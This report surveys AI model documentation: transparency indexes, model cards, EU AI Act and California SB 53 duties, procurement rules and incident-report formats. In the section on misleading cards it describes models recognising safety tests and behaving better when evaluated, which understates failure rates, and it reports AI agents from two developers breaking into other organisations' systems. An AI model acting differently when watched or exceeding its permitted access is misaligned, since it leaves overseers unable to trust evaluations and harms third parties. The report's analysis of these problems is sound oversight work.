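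Some of the fall in the average comes from changes to the Index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own page, explains that the team replaced the original indicators and raised the bar on several, so a company could lose points without disclosing any less. Four of the 13 companies were also new, and they averaged 21.5. The other nine averaged about 49, so the newcomers account for roughly half of the drop from 58. The share of contacted companies that sent in a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. This matters because companies had used their 2024 reports to publish new information on an average of 16.6 indicators.

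But some companies did become less open. Amazon, Anthropic and Google faced the same stricter indicators as Meta and Mistral but lost six points or fewer, so the new criteria are unlikely to explain Meta's loss of 29 points and Mistral's loss of 37. The Index also records that the Israeli company AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but none of them in 2025, although it still had one of the highest scores.

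No 2026 edition of the Index had appeared by early December 2026, so the latest scores describe models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, which both companies have since replaced several times. *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark for the public sector, is the closest thing to an update. It scored the documentation of 39 models from 13 providers on 21 questions based on the EU AI Act. The average was 26.9 out of 42, or 64%. Apertus 70B, a Swiss model designed to comply with the Act, scored highest, with 38. These scores look better than the Index's, but the questions are different and *MÖVE* covers many small open models.

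The choice of questions can reverse a company's ranking. Besides reading cards, Mamirov and colleagues built software that searches the web for a model's documentation, has three language models grade each topic as detailed, mentioned or absent, and takes the majority grade. Running it on 50 models cost less than $3. Most providers scored below 60%, while xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%. But xAI came joint last in the Index, which was published the same month.

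Timing explains part of the difference. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), the Index scored Grok 3, while Mamirov and colleagues' review of leading models used the card that xAI published for Grok 4.1 in November 2025. The weights also differ. Safety tests and critical risks, such as help with weapons, make up 45% of the Atlas score, while training data makes up 15% and the effects of a model's use aren't scored. A company with a reasonable safety section can therefore do well in the Atlas and badly in the Index. The Index is more trustworthy because people made the final judgements and companies could respond to them. Mamirov and colleagues don't report checking their software's grades against a human reader's.

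Their results are more useful for showing which topics are missing across the industry. The biggest gap was in tests of whether a model deceives its users, where the 50 models lost 148 of a possible 200 points, compared with 124 for tests of how often models make things up and 116 for child safety.

AI agents have even less documentation. *Only 4 of 30 Leading AI Agents Publish Agent-Specific Safety Documents* (2026) summarises the AI Agent Index, a study that found system cards for just four of 30 agents. Most developers relied on the documents for the underlying model. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, the study's lead author, Leon Staufer, says this isn't enough because an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, memory and planning.

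### Late and missing cards

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and called it its most capable model yet, but published no model card with it. Fortune (2025) reported that critics said this broke promises Google had made to the US government in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. A six-page card followed in April. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called its safety information "meager" (Fortune, 2025). Google called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate" and said a fuller report would come with the final version of the model.

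On 28 April, according to the campaign group PauseAI, Google added a mention of outside testers to the card without naming them. A longer report came out in late June. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by PauseAI, accusing the company of breaking its pledges. According to Fortune, Google replied that its models undergo "rigorous safety checks", including by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The reply doesn't address the main complaint, that people could use the model for weeks before they could read the results of those checks.

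OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, although the model beat some of the company's existing ones, especially at programming. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that no card would follow because GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model" (*OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report*, 2025). This reasoning has some logic, since a model less capable than one the developer has already tested probably adds little risk of catastrophe. But a business that builds a product on GPT-4.1 needs to know how the model behaves, and the developer alone decides which models count as frontier.

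Meta released its flagship Llama 4 the same month with a model card but, as Stanford HAI notes, no technical report. All three releases came before the EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, so the companies broke at most voluntary promises.

Cards have become more common among leading developers since then. Free Systems' website *Model Cards* turns them into trading cards for easier comparison. In November 2026, it covered 28 models from nine developers, including xAI, Mistral and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot.

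### How a complete card can mislead

A card can cover every topic on a checklist and still mislead, because the developer usually chooses the tests. A developer can run twenty tests and publish only the ten best results, and every figure in the card will be correct. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that developers of frontier models rarely report results on responsible AI benchmarks, such as those for fairness and privacy. Most do report results on capability tests, where high scores help sell the model.

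Even a published score may be inflated. A model may have memorised the answers if the test questions were in its training data. Wan and colleagues found that none of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much their training data overlapped with their tests.

Test conditions vary as well, and reports rarely describe them in full. Reuel and colleagues gathered about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models, from developers and outside testers. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and scoring method, the reports left out at least one setting needed to repeat the test. Where developers and outside testers had reported on the same thing, developers gave none of these settings and outside testers gave 16.6%.

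Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, so readers usually cannot check a score against another source. Where several organisations had published comparable scores, the scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in about half of the cases. If one model's card gives a score of 84 and a rival's gives 80, the difference may therefore come from the test settings. A hospital choosing between the two models should run both on its own cases.

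A model may also recognise a safety test and behave better than it would in real use. According to Mowshowitz's review of OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the card reports that the model showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated.

Suppose, for illustration, that a model breaks its rules in 2% of real tasks but in only 0.1% of tasks that it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of the tests, the developer will measure a failure rate of 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 2%, or 0.48%, about a quarter of the true rate. If the next version behaves exactly the same but recognises 95% of the tests, the measured rate falls to about 0.2%. The model would appear more than twice as safe on the new card, although users would see no difference. Recent improvements in safety scores may be real, but readers need to know how often the model recognised the tests before giving the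 scores much weight.

Studies of completeness can't detect any of these problems. Software that counts keywords credits a card for the word "bias" whether the developer ran a careful test or copied a disclaimer. The Index is stricter but still measures disclosure, so IBM's score of 95 shows that the company is open about its models, not that they are safe or accurate. A completeness check would also have given OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra full credit for reporting health scores, even though the scores were wrong.

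Companies can also tailor their cards to the scoring. Mamirov and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could expand the most heavily weighted sections and neglect the rest. They argue that this is harder because their graders reward specific detail, but a grader that sees only the published text can't verify those details. Longer cards can also be less useful to ordinary readers. Free Systems puts the GPT-6 Astra card at 28,000 words, which would take about two hours to read.

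### Why developers withhold information

Developers and researchers mostly attribute the gaps to cost, trade secrets and security. Mamirov and colleagues point out that thorough documentation needs staff to run safety tests and track data and versions. A company rushing to release a product tends to put this work off. The necessary facts are also spread among engineers, safety teams and communications staff, who may not work together closely.

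Companies can more reasonably blame cost for leaving test results out of a card than for leaving out written descriptions. The employee in Liang and colleagues' experiment wrote a card of about 600 words in 40 minutes, so few companies could say that a basic card is too expensive. But the triage vendor can't report an error rate for patients over eighty until it has collected enough past cases and clinicians have agreed on the right priority for each.

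Companies that say little about their training data, architecture and methods usually do so to protect trade secrets, since rivals could copy whatever worked. IBM's score shows that a company can disclose a great deal and stay in business. It was the only company in the Index to describe its training data in enough detail for outsiders to replicate it, and it gives auditors access to the data. But IBM sells mainly to other businesses, and openness may be worth more to companies that do. The four such companies in the Index earned about five times as many points as the others for disclosing what went into their models. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that the biggest developers want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a high one.

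The risk of copyright suits is another reason to keep quiet about training data.

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, hardware and training data, citing competition and the safety implications of large models. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) used OpenAI as its example of an industry that was becoming less open. The security argument for withholding information is strongest for details that would help an attacker, such as the exact prompts that got a model to assist with a weapon. There is also good reason to keep some test questions private, so that they don't end up in the next model's training data. Neither argument justifies withholding a test's overall result or the name of the organisation that ran it.

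These reasons do little to explain the lack of separate results for different groups of people. Publishing an error rate for patients over eighty would not reveal how the vendor built its tool or help anyone attack it. Testing costs money, but a vendor that recorded its test patients' ages can calculate the rate from results it already has. A vendor that leaves the rate out may not want buyers to see it.

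## What model documentation does the law require, and how do regulators and buyers use it?

European law will eventually require the triage vendor to tell the hospital how accurate its tool is for particular groups of patients. For now, the EU's documentation rules apply to the general-purpose model underneath the tool. That model's developer gives most of its documentation to regulators or to companies that build on the model, and the public gets a summary of the training data. California requires the developers of the largest models to publish more, mainly about catastrophic risks.

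### Who can read what in the EU

The AI Act and the code of practice that supplements it call for six main documents. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has access to more of them than anyone else.

| Document | Main readers | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Public summary of training content | Anyone | Broad sources of a general-purpose model's training data |
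| Information for downstream providers (Annex XII of the Act) | Companies that build the model into their own products | What the model is for and how to integrate it |
| Technical file for a general-purpose model (Annex XI) | The AI Office, on request | Design, training, data, computing power and energy |
| Safety and Security Model Report | The AI Office, before release | Severe risks from the most capable models |
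| Technical file for a high-risk system (Annex IV) | National authorities and certifying bodies | Design, tests and risk management of a product such as the triage tool |
| Instructions for use | The deployer, such as the hospital | Accuracy, limits and necessary human checks |

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice explains how developers can meet their duties on the Annex XI and Annex XII information and the Model Report. Signing it is voluntary. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that signing brings a presumption that the developer complies with the Act. However, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) states that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

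### The public summary of training content

Every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training data on a six-page template from the AI Office. The first section identifies the provider and model and gives the types and rough amount of data. The second covers sources, including public datasets, licensed data, scraped websites, users' data and text generated by other models. The third describes how the provider respected copyright holders' opt-outs and removed illegal content.

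The template requires little detail about the quantity of training data. For text, the provider ticks one of three boxes: under 1 billion tokens (words or parts of words), 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. Maynard's *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* reports that GPT-5.5 and SmolLM3, an open model small enough to run on a laptop, are both in the top band. The boxes for data sources are more informative. OpenAI and Meta ticked "yes" for training on user data, while three small open developers ticked "no".

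The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents the summary as a way for rightsholders to learn about the use of their content. Suppose a local newspaper suspects that a developer trained a model on its articles. According to PYMNTS's *EU Publishes Mandatory Template for Disclosing AI Training Data* (2025), the template covers the top 10% of scraped domain names, so a small paper may not appear even if the developer copied everything it published. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* explains that the AI Office can check whether a provider filled in the template correctly but will not check for individual works. The newspaper would have to prove its case in a national court.

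The duty to publish began in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce it. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for summaries in January 2026 and found four, all from smaller developers, along with a similar document from Microsoft (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). They found none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. In a separate article, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), they suggested that the companies were exploiting the delay in enforcement.

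The dates support them. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July 2026, four days before the enforcement powers began. Google, Meta, Mistral and Anthropic have also published summaries since January. Maynard's more charitable explanation is that models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027. That excuses missing summaries for older models, but the same companies had released newer models in the meantime.

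Blankvoort and colleagues also graded the summaries against 242 questions under two headings. "Transparency" covers whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and "usefulness" covers whether people can find, understand and act on it. Their research group later used the same headings for the big developers' summaries, in the AI Accountability Lab's *Overview of Quality Assessment Findings* and its page on *GPT-5.5*.

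| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 93% (A) | 97% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 11B | SpeakLeash, Poland | 88% (B+) | 71% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87% (B+) | 95% (A) |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 83% (B+) | 86% (B+) |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 68% (C+) | 48% (D+) |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 57% (C) | 48% (D+) |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 53% (C) | 48% (D+) |
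| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33% (D) | 25% (F) |

When asked whether it had used public data, Microsoft answered, "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". OpenAI followed the template but lost points for giving general answers where the template encourages detail.

A low grade doesn't prove a breach, because the researchers counted optional fields as if they were compulsory, to reward providers who filled them in. Some developers also had less to report. Bria, for example, trained only on licensed data, for which the template requires relatively little detail. But small teams with far less money wrote the best summaries, which suggests that cost is a poor excuse for a bad one.

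Nobody outside the companies has confirmed the answers. There is no central register of summaries, and Maynard had to extract one summary from the source code of an interactive web page. The AI Accountability Lab found a summary for *GPT-5.6 Luna* but none for its sister models Sol and Terra.

### The form behind the summary

The Code's transparency chapter includes a longer, non-public form. Developers may use another format, but they must have the information ready when they put a model on the EU market. They must also keep it up to date and store old versions for ten years after the model's release.

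The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* gives different readers different fields, and sometimes different levels of precision.

| Field | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's legal name | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model name and versions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evidence that a copy of the model is authentic | Yes | Yes | No |
| Dates of first release and EU release | Yes | Yes | Yes |
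| Earlier models that this one modifies | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Architecture, in about 20 words | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Design specifications and assumptions | Yes | Yes | No |
| Types of input and output, such as text or images | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum size of inputs and outputs | Yes | No | Yes |
| Number of parameters | Two significant figures | Range | Range |
| Distribution channels | With links and level of access | With links and level of access | List only |
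| Licence | Link | Link | Type only |
| Other available assets, such as code or training data | Yes | No | Yes |
| Acceptable use policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intended or prohibited uses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kinds of AI system the model suits or doesn't suit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Technical means of integration | No | No | Yes |
| Required hardware | No | No | Yes |
| Required software | No | No | Yes |
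| Main steps of training | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reasons for key design choices | Yes | Yes | No |
| Types of data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Broad origin of data, such as web crawling | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How the developer obtained and selected data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amount of data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | No |
| Subjects, regions and languages in the data | Yes | Yes | No |
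| Cleaning and other processing of data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Measures to detect illegal or unsuitable sources | Yes | Yes | No |
| Measures against bias in the data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Training time | Days | Range | No |
| Computing power for training | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No |
| How the developer measured computing power | Yes | Yes | No |
| Energy for training, and how the developer measured it | Yes | Yes | No |
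| Computing power for a sample task after training, and how the developer measured it | Yes | Yes | No |

Companies that build on the model should receive the documentation fields meant for them without asking. The AI Office must request the fields meant for it, state a legal basis and purpose, and ask only for what it strictly needs. National authorities make their requests through the AI Office. Everyone who receives the information must keep it confidential, although the Code encourages developers to consider publishing some of it.

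The form has no field for test results. The triage vendor would learn, for example, that the underlying model accepts text, has between 100 and 500 billion parameters and suits customer support, but not how often it misreads "no chest pain" in a nurse's note or what the developer did about bias in the training data. But the vendor can ask for anything it needs to understand the model's abilities and limits or to meet its own legal duties. A developer that has signed the Code must normally answer within 14 days, though it can protect its trade secrets. The hospital has no such right, because it uses the finished product rather than building on the model.

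Free and open-source models are exempt from these duties unless they are among the most capable. Their developers must still publish a training summary, which is why the table of grades includes them.

### Safety reports and high-risk products

Under the Act, the most capable models carry "systemic risk", meaning the risk of large-scale harm to public health, safety or society. The Act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The chairs who drafted the Code's safety rules said in a statement that they had assumed the rules would cover only about 5 to 15 providers.

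Those that sign the Code must send the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report before release. According to the law firm BCLP, it covers how the developer identified, analysed and reduced systemic risks. The report resembles a system card but is written mainly for a regulator. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) also requires developers to explain why they consider the risks acceptable. They have to publish a summary only where it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

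None of this covers a finished product like the triage tool. If the tool counts as high-risk, the vendor will need a separate technical file once the high-risk rules apply, in December 2027 at the earliest. Annex IV of the Act lists what the file must contain, including the system's purpose, design, data, human oversight, test methods and results, risk management and plans for monitoring after the sale. The file must also give the system's accuracy for the specific groups of people the vendor intends it to be used on.

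The hospital will receive instructions for use, but not the file. The instructions must give the tool's overall accuracy and, "when appropriate", its performance for specific groups. That phrase leaves the vendor some discretion, but the vendor would struggle to argue that age is irrelevant to a tool that ranks emergency patients. The hospital should therefore receive the missing error rate for people over eighty.

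Smaller vendors can use a simplified technical file. Orrick explains that the Digital Omnibus extended this option to companies with fewer than 750 employees and either annual turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. The Omnibus also gave the AI Office sole supervision of products whose developer also built the underlying model. The triage vendor used another company's model, so a national authority would normally supervise the tool and could get the model's documentation through the AI Office.

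### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 relies more on publication. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill just before it passed, describes two public documents.

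The first is a frontier AI framework, which only the larger companies must write. It explains how the company assesses catastrophic risks, when a risk is high enough to require safeguards, and how the company decides whether to release a model. It also covers outside assessors, protecting the model from theft, and risks from using a model inside the company. The company must follow its framework and review it every year. After making a significant change, the company has 30 days to publish the new version and explain the change.

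The second is a transparency report for each new or substantially modified model. All frontier developers must list the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, and give the public a way to contact them. The larger companies must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card that contains this information counts as the report, so OpenAI and Anthropic can meet this requirement with documents they already publish.

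The law therefore gives part of a system card legal force. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A catastrophic risk is one of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident involving weapons, certain autonomous crimes or loss of control. OpenAI's wrong health scores for GPT-6 Astra would not meet this definition, and a triage tool that misjudged heart attacks one at a time across hundreds of hospitals probably wouldn't either.

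Developers may black out trade secrets and security details in the published documents, but they must describe and justify what they removed and keep the full text for five years. Larger developers also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, usually every three months.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier draft. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, that is 0.2% of revenue, and the EU's maximum fine would be at least 15 times as large. The Assembly's analysis also notes that SB 53 sets no standard for the content of a framework. Developers therefore have a reason to write vague frameworks that promise little, since a detailed one gives them more ways to break the law.

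New York and Illinois have followed California closely. New York's RAISE Act, which the state rewrote to resemble SB 53, takes effect in January 2027 and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations. It also creates an office to oversee developers (Dunne, *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, 2026). The original bill would have required outside audits, but lawmakers removed that requirement after heavy lobbying, according to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026).

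The governor of Illinois signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls it the first state law to require a yearly independent audit of AI developers' compliance. A disclosure to the state and protections for whistleblowers start in January 2027, and frameworks and audits start in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

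The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois law to American securities law, which makes companies disclose risks and leaves investors to judge them. Investors have an easier job than readers of AI disclosures, though, because they can read audited accounts in a standard format, while each AI developer still chooses its own tests and risk thresholds.

### What regulators have done with the documents

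In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission says its first choice for enforcing the AI Act is "technical compliance dialogues" with developers. If these aren't enough, it can demand documents, test a model itself, order safeguards, impose fines or have a model withdrawn from the market.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions. The Office also opened channels for complainants, whistleblowers and companies that build on other firms' models, so the triage vendor can now report a developer that won't answer its questions.

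Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, described the requests to Euractiv in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked developers of the most advanced models how they prevent theft, what access they give outside evaluators, how they respond to safety recommendations and how they monitor use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. These included developers that had not published a training summary or had ignored informal questions. A company that fails to answer can expect a second request and then a fine.

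In October, the news site Euronews reported that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. According to Euronews, as relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), the Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Virkkunen listed much the same topics as in August, so these may be the same requests. The Act may not cover the incidents. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some lawyers think an exemption for research puts such testing outside the law. On 4 December, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

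This is a real use of documentation, but regulators needed more than the developers had volunteered. More documents may not solve the problem. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that developers still decide what "safe" means, which test results are conclusive and when to stop testing, without having to disclose these as decisions. Lena proposes a public list of each developer's decisions that wouldn't dictate them. An official could then see, for example, that one company stopped testing after two weeks and another after two months.

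A similar problem arose in California in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI had rated the model as a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that this rating required, under OpenAI's own framework, safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developer's intentions, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

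OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the wording of its framework was ambiguous and the safeguards were necessary only for models that could also work on their own for long periods, which it did not believe this one could do. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53, and without such a suit no court will decide which reading is right. Because of the law, outsiders can at least compare the company's conduct with a published promise. But a company has a considerable advantage in such a dispute when it both writes and interprets the rules.

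*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and the government checks their claims. Among other things, the report recommends strengthening California's ability to evaluate models, which suggests that government checking is still the weaker part of this approach.

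### What public buyers and hospitals can demand

A large customer can demand documentation through a contract without waiting for a regulator. The US government made this a policy in December 2025, when the White House budget office issued memo M-26-04 on buying large language models. Federal agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy; model, system or data cards; guidance for users; and a way to report problematic output. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures.

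The memo implements an order from President Trump against what the administration calls "woke AI". Its criteria for models are truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Agencies can ask for more detail when they need it, such as how the vendor trained the model, how it tested for bias and what any reseller changed. A card could therefore satisfy the memo by covering political bias in detail while omitting the model's accuracy for older patients. But the government is such a large customer that vendors may end up preparing cards for all their customers.

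US health rules require more clinical detail. Since January 2025, a rule known as HTI-1 has required makers of federally certified electronic health records to show users 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply. These include the tool's purpose, the patients it is meant for, uses to avoid, the training data and how the developer tried to make it fair. The list also covers tests on outside data, measures of accuracy, and plans for maintenance and updates. Most of these items resemble those in "Model Cards for Model Reporting", the paper by Mitchell and colleagues.

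A doctor can look up these facts inside the records software, which is a better place for them than a PDF on a developer's website. But the rule has a large gap. If the hospital bought its triage tool separately, the records company would have to provide space for the facts but would not have to fill it, so a user could find the page empty.

In December 2025, the federal health-IT office proposed repealing these disclosure requirements as part of HTI-5, a wider plan to cut regulation. Without the requirements, a hospital would have to negotiate for the same 31 facts in each contract. A big hospital group could probably get them, but a small rural hospital might not.

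Private buyers will also have more documentation to consult when they choose AI vendors. The law firm Thompson Coburn advises companies to use developers' transparency reports, audit summaries and incident disclosures. It also expects developers to pass duties on to their customers, such as using a model only for disclosed purposes and reporting misuse.

### Bills of materials and signed models

An AI bill of materials shows a buyer's security team which models, datasets and software libraries a product contains, with their versions and licences. It extends the software bill of materials, which companies already use to find products that contain a faulty library. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, both have fields for AI models, and CycloneDX can include a model card.

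Suppose a researcher discovers that version 2.1 of an open model leaks text from its training data. A hospital with 60 AI products could search their bills of materials and, within minutes, find the three that use that version. Without bills of materials, the hospital would have to write to every vendor. The search works only if vendors record versions correctly, but the fields they fill in most often are those that identify a model. Sidhpurwala and colleagues had earlier proposed linking bills of materials to model cards, so that the same search could also find information about a model's known hazards.

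A buyer can use a signed model file to check that the installed model is the one listed in the bill of materials, which the bill alone doesn't prove. The developer runs the file through a hash function, which produces a short digital fingerprint, and signs the fingerprint with a secret key. The buyer's software recalculates the fingerprint and checks the signature with the developer's public key. If someone has changed even one parameter, the fingerprints won't match. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a common tool for signing models in 2025.

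A valid signature can't show that the model is accurate or that nobody tampered with the training data before the model was signed. It also helps little when a model runs on the developer's own servers, because the customer never receives a file to check. The EU form includes a field for the fingerprint of a model distributed as a file, but only regulators receive the fingerprint through the form. Companies that install the model could check the fingerprint every time they do so, but they have to get it elsewhere.

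### Do buyers read any of this?

There is little evidence that buyers read model documentation, or that it changes what they buy. The best experiment so far is Liang and colleagues' study of Hugging Face, in which new cards were associated with more downloads for one batch of models but not for a larger one. A hospital signing a five-year contract has more reason to read the card than someone downloading a free model in a few seconds with no commitment, and it usually has lawyers and clinicians to help.

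Buyers may still struggle to use the documentation. Sidhpurwala and colleagues warn that the lack of a standard structure will confuse buyers who want to compare products with their own needs and tolerance for risk. The new laws only partly fix this. The EU has standardised the training summary, but this is more useful to a copyright holder than to a buyer such as a hospital. SB 53 lets each developer choose the format of its transparency report.

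Procurement rules that require model cards are also weak evidence that buyers use them, because an agency can collect a card and file it unread. A better study would ask hospital purchasing teams to choose from the same set of triage tools, show half the teams error rates by age and the rest only average error rates, and compare their choices.

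## What goes into an AI incident report, and where are reports collected?

The main formats for incident reports all cover what happened, which AI system played a part, whom it harmed and why. Many of their fields require information that only the company behind the system has. Public collections rely mostly on news stories and other disclosures, and are useful for finding examples but poor sources of statistics.

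### What a report is for

People use incident reports to warn others, hold someone responsible, find causes and count incidents. Each purpose requires different facts about an incident, such as a man's heart attack after a triage tool made a mistake.

To warn other hospitals, a report needs the tool's name and version, the kind of patient it misjudged and advice on what to do immediately, but the cause can be added later. To hold someone responsible, a regulator or court needs names and dates, including who supplied the tool, when the vendor first heard of the fault and what the vendor did next.

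An engineer looking for the cause needs the nurse's exact note, the tool's full output and a list of recent updates. Staffing that night may matter as much as the software. Sidhu and colleagues therefore want organisations to preserve records of approvals, safeguards and design changes as well as technical logs. Reports of near misses also help, because near misses are so common. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm.

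A statistician doesn't need most of this detail. To count incidents, they need a fixed list of harms, a rule for what counts as one incident, and the number of patients the tool ranked. Long written accounts are ideal for the engineer but hard to combine into statistics.

One form could hold all these fields, but the goals of learning and accountability would conflict. The EU's rule for high-risk systems has this problem, because a single report to a regulator is supposed to serve several aims. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) lists them as early detection of risks, accountability, quick action and public trust.

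### What aviation does differently

Wei and Heim describe reporting systems by seven design choices. The table shows these choices for the EU rule and for the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), a confidential American scheme dating from 1975.

| Design choice | ASRS | EU rule for high-risk AI |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning | Learning and accountability |
| Who reports to whom | Aviation workers to NASA, which does not regulate airlines | Mainly providers to national regulators |
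| Type of incident | Safety | Safety and fundamental rights |
| Stage of risk | Mostly hazards and near misses | Mostly actual harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary | Compulsory |
| Anonymity | NASA removes identifying details | The form names the company and its contacts |
| What follows | NASA shares warnings about hazards | Investigation and possible regulatory action |

A pilot who nearly lands on the wrong runway can report it to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, and the aviation regulator generally can't use the report to punish the pilot. The system has received more than two million reports.

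Confidentiality alone doesn't explain the success of ASRS. America's rail regulator set up a similar scheme, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part, and some of those later left because they thought it ineffective. The aviation regulator, by contrast, involved the industry early in the design of ASRS. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be as cooperative as the aviation industry, because the developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical information. Labour unions also help run some of aviation's other voluntary schemes, but AI companies have almost no unions.

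Who can report matters because automated monitoring misses many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a 2025 study of generative AI cloud services by Yan and colleagues, in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those were operational failures at cloud providers, which have strong reasons to install good alarms. Software can detect an unresponsive server more easily than a wrong triage category, so hospitals probably depend even more on people to report incidents.

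### Four formats compared

The OECD built its reporting framework from four sources: its scheme for classifying AI systems, its portal on product recalls, its AI Incidents Monitor and the independent AI Incident Database. Together they contained 88 possible criteria. The OECD kept the 10 that appeared in at least three sources, then added 19 that supplied important missing details, for a total of 29.

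The OECD cut technical criteria most heavily. Of the 88 criteria, 30 concerned the system's data, model or tasks, and the OECD kept six of these, compared with 23 of the other 58. This makes the form easier for a patient or journalist to complete but less useful to an engineer.

Seven of the 29 criteria are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's link to the incident, information about the submitter, supporting material, the severity and the type of harm. The date and the system's name, version and developer are optional. Someone could therefore file a valid report that a triage tool missed a heart attack without identifying the tool, and that report would be useless as a warning. Countries that adopt the framework can make more criteria mandatory.

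The European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025) is a draft form with much more detail about the product. Its designers seem to have adapted a form for physical goods, since it has boxes for a serial number, batch number and firmware version, and refers at one point to the "manufacturer". It has no box for a general-purpose model inside the product, so the triage vendor would have to mention the large developer's model in a written description.

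The form's only measure of scale is an estimated number of "users affected". The triage tool's users are nurses, not patients like the man with chest pain, so a vendor that read the form literally could leave out every patient. The form handles dates better. It has separate boxes for when the incident happened, when someone detected it and when the company realised it had to report it, so a regulator can see where any delay occurred.

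A different form covers the most capable general-purpose models. The Commission published it on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025), and its fields follow the code of practice. The code's chapter on the subject, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists nine items, including the chain of events, the inputs and outputs that led to the harm, any safeguards that failed or were bypassed, related patterns such as near misses, and what the developer thinks the authorities should do.

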